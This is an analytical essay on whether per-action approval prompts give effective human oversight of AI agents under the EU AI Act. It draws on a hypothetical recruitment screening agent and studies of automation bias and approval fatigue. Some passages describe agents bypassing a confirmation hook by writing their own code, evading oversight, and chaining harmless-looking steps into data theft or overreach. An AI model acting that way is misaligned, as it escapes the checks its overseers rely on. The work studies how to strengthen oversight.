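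Royce Priem, commenting on Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a thread on a forum hosted by the European Commission, reads items (d) and (e) as assuming that there is time to intervene. Priem's test is whether the action was still reversible when the human acted. This is Priem's opinion, not the Commission's, but it fits the text well. It also yields the best argument for approval prompts. If an action can't be undone, a person can only make a difference beforehand, so a prompt is most useful before such an action and needs to show the most information then.

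### When the Act itself demands confirmation

Article 14(5) deals with remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (The requirement falls away for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.)

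The legislature explicitly required people to confirm individual results where it wanted them to, and it included no such requirement for recruitment. The natural inference is that confirmation is optional in recruitment, and that a screening agent doesn't breach Article 14 merely by rejecting a candidate without asking a person first. Its provider would then have to ensure effective oversight in some other way.

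Paragraph 5 also supports an inference more favourable to prompts. It requires the oversight measures in paragraph 3 to ensure that the double check takes place, so confirming individual results is a recognised form of oversight. This counts against the view that approving single actions has no place in Article 14.

Both are inferences from the wording, and they are compatible. A provider may choose confirmation, and if it does, the confirmation counts to some extent toward effective oversight. Two details limit how much it counts. The double check applies "in addition" to the other measures, so it doesn't replace them. The two people must also verify the match before they confirm it. If two recruiters each click "Allow once" on a prompt that shows only a candidate number and a status, they have confirmed the match without verifying it.

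### The argument that a hook is enough

The case for relying on a confirmation hook can be set out as follows:

1. Article 14 requires that a person can intervene in a high-risk system while it is in use.
2. An agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls.
3. A confirmation hook lets a person see every call that matters and block it before it takes effect.
4. A person who can block every harmful call can prevent the harm.
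5. So people can effectively oversee an agent that has a confirmation hook.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) come closest to defending this in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They describe a "policy engine", a program that checks each step an agent proposes and can pause the agent until a person approves. They call such a pause "a direct implementation" of Article 14. At least two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company that makes a policy engine, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

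What they defend is more demanding than an ordinary hook. Their engine shows the relevant history to a responsible person and logs the decision, and it chooses when to ask. Each policy takes into account which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it wants to do next and what the organisation's other agents have been doing. It returns a probability *p* that the next step would break a rule. The engine then combines the policies into the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

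*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.3, *v* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The organisation decides how high *v* must be before the engine prompts a person. By contrast, a hook that fires whenever the agent calls `set_candidate_status` uses only the tool's name. Nobody has calibrated the scores in Kyvvu's current product against actual violations, so 0.44 indicates how worrying a step looks but is not yet a real probability.

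Kaptein and colleagues caution that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 and defeat its purpose. But the text itself includes the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 and states the purpose in paragraph 2, so a measure that defeats the purpose doesn't satisfy the letter either.

Others support approval of individual actions but do not claim that it is sufficient. AAIF advises companies to require approval before any action that could affect someone's rights, money, employment or access to a service, which would include rejecting C-0417. In the forum post *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), Henri Sirkkavaara argues that Article 14 has force for agents only when it is applied to individual actions. Sirkkavaara, whose post promotes an open-source tool called Vaara for this purpose, proposes that the system permit each consequential action, deny it or send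 it to a person, and record why. The paper *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) treats a structured record as possible evidence of oversight, but not as fulfilling the legal duty.

### Where the argument breaks down

Article 14 requires more than the ability to intervene. The overseer must also be able to understand, monitor and interpret the system, and a hook by itself provides little help with that. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the article rests on naive assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. If they are right, the problem extends beyond approval prompts, and some agents may be unable to meet Article 14 by any means.

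An agent can also affect people without making a call that someone would think to hold for approval. Suppose the screening agent moves five candidates to "interview" and leaves everyone else, including C-0417, at "pending" until the vacancy closes. C-0417 loses the job even though the agent never calls the rejection tool and no prompt mentions them.

A hook may also miss some calls. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to run code could write its own function for sending emails and bypass the tool that the organisation controls. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent may evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, because language models learn from texts full of people and machines doing so. The provider of a screening agent can mostly close this gap by giving the agent no way to run code and no direct access to the database.

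The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the harm lies in some call that a person could block. Sirkkavaara gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks innocent, but together they are a textbook pattern of data theft. A prompt that showed the earlier steps next to the proposed one could help a reviewer spot the pattern. Remy Wehrung, replying to Sirkkavaara, would start earlier and ask why anyone gave the agent all three permissions together. Wehrung argues that Article 14 also requires people to "justify every delegated authority".

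Sometimes the harm comes from one kind of decision repeated many times, and even a full history of the case doesn't help the reviewer much. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines the less important ones. Turning down a student's request for a meeting is defensible each time because something more urgent is always waiting, but after a term the student has had no supervision. In the recruitment firm, the agent might treat a career break as a mild negative. A recruiter who read each CV and the reason for each rejection could honestly approve them all. Only someone who compared the results across all 240 applicants would notice that the rejected candidates with career breaks were nearly all women. Article 14 is meant to prevent this kind of discrimination, but a reviewer can't see it in any individual prompt.

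Kaptein and colleagues accept most of this. Although they call a pause for approval a direct implementation of Article 14, they write that human approval without further structure is unscalable, incomplete and "gameable", meaning that someone can lead an agent to the approval point through a series of harmless-looking steps.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so whether an approval prompt is enough depends on the case. If an agent proposes three rejections a week to a recruiter who has interviewed all three people, a prompt may be most of the oversight needed. If the agent works through 240 applications in an afternoon and chooses its own tools, the same prompt falls well short. A provider that doesn't know which way customers will use the agent should design for the second case.

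### Approving actions or overseeing the system

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approval and oversight differ in kind. A person is "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without them, as when a host rejects C-0417 only after a recruiter clicks to approve. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them, as when a host rejects C-0417 at midnight unless a recruiter objects. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

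On this account, an overseer is someone who can intervene in a system and is systematically prepared to monitor it and step in, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Overseers don't have to take part in every decision, and having to click "approve" each time doesn't make someone an overseer if they rubber-stamp whatever comes up.

This explains why a firm can have a human in every decision and still have no oversight, but it's a weaker guide to the law. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms, and Article 14(5) prescribes an oversight measure that looks very much like a gate. A gate also helps the candidate if the recruiter is off sick, because C-0417's application stays pending, whereas a switch would let the rejection through.

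One person can hold both positions, and in a small firm the recruiter probably will. Baum and Laux consider this risky, because someone involved in a process can find it hard to keep a critical distance from it. They suggest adding layers of oversight. The recruiter could keep answering prompts while a colleague who doesn't handle the vacancy reviews the pattern of rejections, and somebody else checks that the firm follows the law. The host could also show the recruiter where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

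Baum and colleagues doubt that approving each action and reviewing overall patterns are enough to oversee agents, even together. They argue that approving each action destroys the autonomy that makes an agent worth using, while reviewing patterns is too coarse and comes too late for harm that builds up. They would add limits set before the agent starts. Their point about autonomy is weak as a reading of Article 14, because the Act gives deployers no right to a fast agent and slow oversight can still be effective. Baum and colleagues accept that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight needs such limits and current technology can't provide them properly.

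For the screening agent, an approval prompt can reasonably count as one of the measures under Article 14(3), and it is useful where an action is hard to undo. The prompt doesn't satisfy Article 14 on its own, because someone must also be able to monitor the results as a whole and stop the agent.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues offer a test that works for prompts and for other kinds of oversight. They start from the aim of reducing risk, as Article 14(2) does, and argue that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to achieve it. How much of each is enough depends on the context.

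Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter seems to have it, since "Deny" blocks the call. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only appear to change something. "Deny" would be a pseudo-option if the agent kept proposing the same rejection until somebody allowed it, or if the database automatically closed every application still pending after two weeks.

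Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The prompt about C-0417 fails most clearly here, because nothing on the screen gives the recruiter a reason to check the employment dates, which the agent got wrong. The recruiter doesn't need perfect knowledge or an account of how the model works, but they do need to be able to discover that error.

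Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A person can lose it through severe tiredness or a job so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off. The evidence on automation bias and approval fatigue bears on whether answering approval prompts is such a job.

The overseer also has to want to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues give an example close to the hiring case here, in which the overseer must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look weaker on paper. They concede that this condition has little direct equivalent in the Act, which concerns what people do, not what they want. A provider could therefore satisfy every item in Article 14(4) and still give the system to an overseer who has good reasons not to intervene.

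The prompt's design can add to those reasons. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its mistakes uncorrected. A host that requires a written explanation for "Deny" but not for "Allow once" makes approval the easier choice, whatever the recruiter thinks of the candidate.

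## Automation bias and what people do at approval prompts

A recruiter can spot the misread employment dates by opening C-0417's CV, but whether they open it depends partly on how much they trust the agent and how many prompts they have already answered that day.

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are usually outside Article 14, and the main experiment on hiring didn't involve an agent. Applying either to the recruiter therefore takes some judgment.

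### Automation bias, approval fatigue and habituation

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for vulnerabilities, describes two errors that result from automation bias, which is relying too much on an automated system. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the recruiter does by approving C-0417's rejection. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a CV that the agent skipped.

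The cleanest way to measure automation bias is to ask people for a judgment, show them wrong advice, and count how often they abandon a correct answer. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, credits the method to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The method doesn't work at an ordinary approval prompt, because people see the agent's decision before forming their own view. A recruiter, for example, sees the word "rejected" before assessing the candidate.

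*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Having a senior recruiter answer the approval prompts would therefore probably help, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

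Researchers can measure approval fatigue, the drop in attention over many prompts, by planting a bad action early in some sessions and late in others and comparing how often people catch it.

Habituation is narrower than fatigue. People stop noticing a warning because they have seen it so often, even if they are well rested. Researchers measure this by comparing responses to the same warning on early and later exposures. If people catch fewer planted actions late in a session, the cause could be fatigue, habituation or both.

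Concern about how well people supervise machines is older than AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people allocate attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Security researchers found similar behaviour on phones and in browsers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and others in which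 repeated security warnings made people less attentive.

### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment on approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company was about to make an automated reviewer the default for many users. This reviewer is an AI model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

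The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from those figures:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
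| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. A second check is most useful for commands the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked.

That calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. They might relax further, expecting it to catch everything, or read more carefully because it had spared them the routine prompts.

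The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show it. If careful testers worked slowly and rarely reached 50 prompts, part of the decline would be due to there being fewer of them in the later group.

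Fatigue can explain only some of the failures, since roughly five out of six testers approved the command even early on. A firm might prevent the decline by giving its recruiter regular breaks, but the recruiter might still miss most errors.

### How far the result carries over to a recruiter

The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose from a bad command. This probably made them less careful than a developer at work, though knowing that somebody was evaluating them would have had the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

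The recruiter's job is also harder than a developer's in one respect, because a competent developer can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, while the recruiter's prompt doesn't reveal the mistake about C-0417. But a recruiter who has met some of the candidates may care more about the answer than a paid tester cares about a test machine.

Anthropic was defending a product change, and chose both the commands and the comparison. The headline figures also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some of the missing data. In tests of an earlier version, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a small but more realistic sample.

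The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that a somewhat better test environment probably wouldn't close it. The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to recruiters, but it is good evidence that a person at an approval prompt can fail to provide a reliable check, even when the danger is visible on the screen. Whether an automated reviewer could lawfully take over any of the human's role is a separate question.

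### What users approve, and what they stop reading

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and its earlier article put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users aren't reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also suspects that many users approve by reflex.

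The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different one, but it does show that people will refuse an agent when they have an opinion on the question. The nearest equivalent in the recruitment firm would be to show the recruiter the agent's screening criteria before the agent opened the first CV.

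Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. These rules often covered whole programming languages, which in practice lets the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is inside the script.

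Since these are all reports of damage, they don't show how often standing approvals cause no harm. Anthropic's comparison favours its automated reviewer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work. An AI model also judged which sessions contained such actions.

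Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely the practitioners looked at a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a host offers "Always allow" after the recruiter has approved the agent's rejection of thirty candidates in a row, the recruiter may accept because they are tired of the prompts, without having concluded that the agent judges candidates well.

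### Independent studies of people supervising agents

People do much better in some settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by buying travel insurance, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away.

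In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far and about 94% of the necessary ones. Thirty of their 96 mistaken approvals were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some people might reasonably have welcomed. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the actions that went too far.

These participants blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study, so they clearly weren't approving everything by reflex. Several differences between the studies could explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and included the recipient, the data or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They also answered only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. An approval prompt with technical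 text in a long run of harmless calls has none of these advantages.

In a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. Participants still approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions. So cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more discerning, at least in a session this short.

The third group set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but then approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were prompted about. The figures don't establish why, since this group saw prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, although the third group blocked the least.

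Yan's simulation had no real consequences, but Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between how people felt and how they performed in a laboratory. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a "silent" defect, which the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

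Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did.

Participants became more alert after seeing the agent make a mistake, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is a hint at most. If recruiters behave similarly, seeing the agent make an obvious mistake may not make them more careful when they review a candidate's rejection an hour later.

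Supervising an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either used websites themselves or watched recordings of an agent using them. The sites contained 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. People watching the agent avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone, did equally well on four and worse on two. Yet they noticed fewer of the manipulations, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant hadn't seen the products that the agent didn't pick.

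This study also offers some support for approval prompts, because participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as placing an order. But those requests were rare and came when people expected to make a decision, whereas the recruiter gets a request for every candidate.

### What careful review would cost

Suppose the agent proposes to reject 200 of the 240 applicants in one day, and the recruiter spends 45 seconds on each prompt. Reviewing all 200 would take two and a half hours. In 45 seconds the recruiter could open a CV and compare the employment dates, but could hardly assess a candidate from scratch.

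Yan's participants took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed the recruiter would finish in 26 minutes. But unlike Yan's participants, the recruiter can't answer the prompts from the text on the screen. Answering each one in eight seconds would save the recruiter two hours a day, but it would mean approving rejections without opening the CVs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a low-stakes randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. The recruiter's prompt creates the same problem, because the recruiter can approve with one click but must leave the prompt and search for the CV to find a reason to refuse.

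Adding an explanation to the prompt might not fix this. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph about C-0417's "insufficient experience" could make the rejection more convincing without making the dates easier to check. People also rely less on the AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation.

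Another option is to ask for approval less often. Turan, in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), imagines one guard that refers five actions a day to a human and another that refers 500. The second guard's routine questions use up attention that the human needs for the dangerous action, though most people would call that guard safer. Turan concludes that referring only some actions is safer than referring all of them.

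AI companies take a similar view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness of approving every action, while Microsoft argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions. All three sell agents that are more attractive with fewer interruptions, so their argument is partly commercial. Prompting less often would also give the recruitment firm limited help. A coding host can skip the prompt for reading a file, but each of the firm's 200 rejections is a high-impact action that would still need approval.

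### HR and banking professionals who overrode the AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with recruiters. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". They added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for job performance, and played a game that tested whether they would repay money lent to them. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with other characteristics, and a "fair" model used only the other characteristics.

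Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had advice from the fair model and others had it from the generic one. The screen showed each applicant's characteristics, the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

The professionals followed the AI much less than one would expect from the literature on automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

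The professionals also did not follow the fair model more than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this tendency, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and also against Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals' own preferences continued to affect their choices.

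Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab likewise reported in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice.

That label fits the low rate of agreement but understates the AI's influence. The generic model changed the direction of gender discrimination even though the professionals often overrode it. An overseer can distrust an AI system and still be influenced by it, and a small effect on each choice can harm a whole group of candidates.

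The experiment is a limited guide to approval prompts. The professionals had the relevant information when they chose between two people, whereas the recruiter has very little when allowing or denying a proposal. They also made only 12 choices, so the results don't show the effects of fatigue. In later interviews, 13 participants described putting their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

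### A duty to make people aware

Article 14(4)(b) deals with automation bias in one clause, which requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history doesn't explain why the legislature singled out this bias.

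Awareness is a weak requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. A provider could then comply with one sentence in the manual, such as "Users may tend to accept the agent's recommendations too readily." The clause also leaves out measures that reduce the bias without raising awareness of it. For example, if the firm cut the recruiter's daily prompts from 200 to 40, the recruiter might make fewer mistakes without learning more about automation bias.

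Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received an explicit warning about the generic model but followed it as often as the fair one, which suggests that a warning may not be enough. The warning concerned the AI's bias, not participants' own tendency to rely on the AI, so the experiment doesn't directly test what Article 14(4)(b) requires.

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of over-reliance. It designs the interface, chooses what information to show and writes the instructions. But over-reliance also depends on the overseer's training, workload, accountability and working environment, most of which the deployer controls, and on personal factors such as tiredness. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this mismatch to the Act's roots in product safety law, which focuses on whoever supplies the product.

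They would close the gap through Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose a competent overseer and support them. Since automation bias is important enough to be named in the Act, they think it plausible that deployers must also help the overseer stay aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes. A deployer could dispute this, because Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias.

### Whether the measures have to work

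Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than inform the overseer, and they reject the objection that what the overseer actually keeps in mind is outside the provider's control. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that this requirement is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the awareness measures worked. On their reading, the provider must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely, and evidence that over-reliance occurred can count as evidence of a breach, which can lead to a substantial fine.

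A provider could reply that item (b) mentions awareness of bias, not a reduction in it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should demand a reduction directly, which suggests that it doesn't plainly do so already. Still, the provider must also satisfy paragraph 1. If overseers approve nearly every planted error, it would be hard to say that people can effectively oversee the system, however good the warning in the manual.

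The Act also does not specify what the measures should be. Laux and Ruschemeier look to American work on implicit bias in courts, which suggests placing reminders in the interface, slowing decisions down, simplifying the task and keeping a record that may reveal a pattern. A provider could build each of these into an approval prompt.

They would like the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, possibly through a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system because of the cost.

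### Too much distrust

Measures against over-reliance can also make people trust a system too little. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) has an incentive to make overseers doubt the system, for example by adding "The agent may be wrong about this candidate" to every prompt. The provider can then cite the warning as evidence of compliance, while the deployer and the candidates are harmed if a recruiter starts overruling sound recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid properly. If the same warning appears on 200 prompts and nearly all the proposals are correct, the recruiter may also stop noticing it.

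Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias might reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide. That is a coherent position about autonomy, but it does little to protect job applicants. If an agent recommends an Italian applicant for interview and a recruiter who prefers Germans denies the tool call, the applicant loses the interview because of human prejudice. Article 14(2) aims to protect fundamental rights and doesn't exempt the risks that remain when a person overrules the system.

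### Proving bias from one decision

The host's log shows that the recruiter approved C-0417's rejection, but not why. Laux and Ruschemeier say a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. An experiment that recreates the recruiter's working conditions could provide them, but would probably cost too much for one case. There is also no standard test for a person's susceptibility to automation bias.

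They therefore expect courts to rely on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight. An expert could examine what the provider told the overseer about automation bias and check the timestamps for signs of inattention. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support for using time as evidence, because participants who caught defects took nearly twice as long. But a fast click doesn't prove carelessness. If an applicant for a nursing post has no nursing qualification, a few seconds with the CV may be enough.

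The recruiter's own account would be less helpful, because a recruiter could honestly testify that they always check the agent's proposals and be mistaken. People who missed defects in that study were usually confident that the solution met the requirements, and Yan's participants felt in control whichever design they used.

Proving automation bias also requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider considers selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the firm invites four men and three women. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the result fails the provider's test by one person. An overseer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law, which depends less on statistics, wouldn't necessarily treat the provider's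 threshold as decisive. Unless people can agree that the result was wrong, they can't show that automation bias led the overseer to accept it.

C-0417's case is easier in this respect, because anyone with the CV can confirm that the agent misread the dates. But that doesn't explain why the recruiter let the mistake through.

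## Competence, training and authority of the person who clicks

C-0417's rejection may have gone through mainly because of the firm's decisions rather than the recruiter's. The firm decided who would answer the agent's prompts, what that person learned beforehand and how many prompts they had to clear in a day. Article 26(2) of the AI Act regulates those choices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support.

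For Annex III systems, the duty to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support begins on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Act defines none of these four terms, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. The word "necessary" ties each term to the task, so a recruiter could be qualified to oversee one agent and not another.

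The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published detailed advice on human oversight. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes false assumptions about oversight and cases in which they did harm. In May 2026 the EDPS added a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Neither document interprets Article 26. The report disclaims any legal interpretation, and the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so a recruitment firm could follow every item on the checklist and still have to argue that it complied with the Act.

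### Four tests at an approval prompt

A person is competent to approve an agent's calls if they can recognise a wrong one when they have the relevant documents. Without the documents, even an expert could not judge the prompt about C-0417. The EDPS thinks that oversight of specialised decisions may only work if the person knows the field, as a radiologist knows scans. Its checklist includes testing people periodically without the system's help. The recruitment firm could do this by giving the recruiter thirty old applications without the agent's proposals and checking how well the recruiter sorts them.

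Training passes the test if it teaches the person how this particular agent fails. The EDPS wants operators to study sample failures and learn how to respond to the common ones, because research has found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. For the screening agent, a trainer could give the recruiter a dozen proposed rejections, some based on misread dates, and ask them to find the bad ones.

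A change in a system's logic can also make earlier training obsolete, so the EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever the system changes. For example, if the vendor replaces a model that misreads dates with one that misjudges foreign qualifications, a recruiter trained on the old model would be checking for the wrong errors.

Authority means that the person may refuse without penalty. A "Deny" button makes refusal technically possible, but only the employer can permit it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The checklist recommends including the power to override in the task description and letting operators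 halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

The recruiter also needs authority to approve. A host's "Allow once" button doesn't give someone the power to turn candidates away if they didn't already have it. "Always allow" arguably requires even more authority, because it hands a whole class of decisions to the agent.

Support mainly means giving the person enough time. Checking 200 proposed rejections for 45 seconds each takes two and a half hours, and assessing them properly would take far longer. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Support also includes somebody to turn to, and the checklist has a formal escalation procedure for cases where a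 person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence.

### A user and an assigned overseer

In an agent protocol, the "user" is whoever is using the host application, who may not be the person the deployer chose to oversee the system. The host can detect that someone is using it, but it has no record of whom the deployer chose unless someone has configured it with that information. The approval prompt therefore goes to whoever is using the host, and that person may have none of the competence, training, authority or support that Article 26(2) requires.

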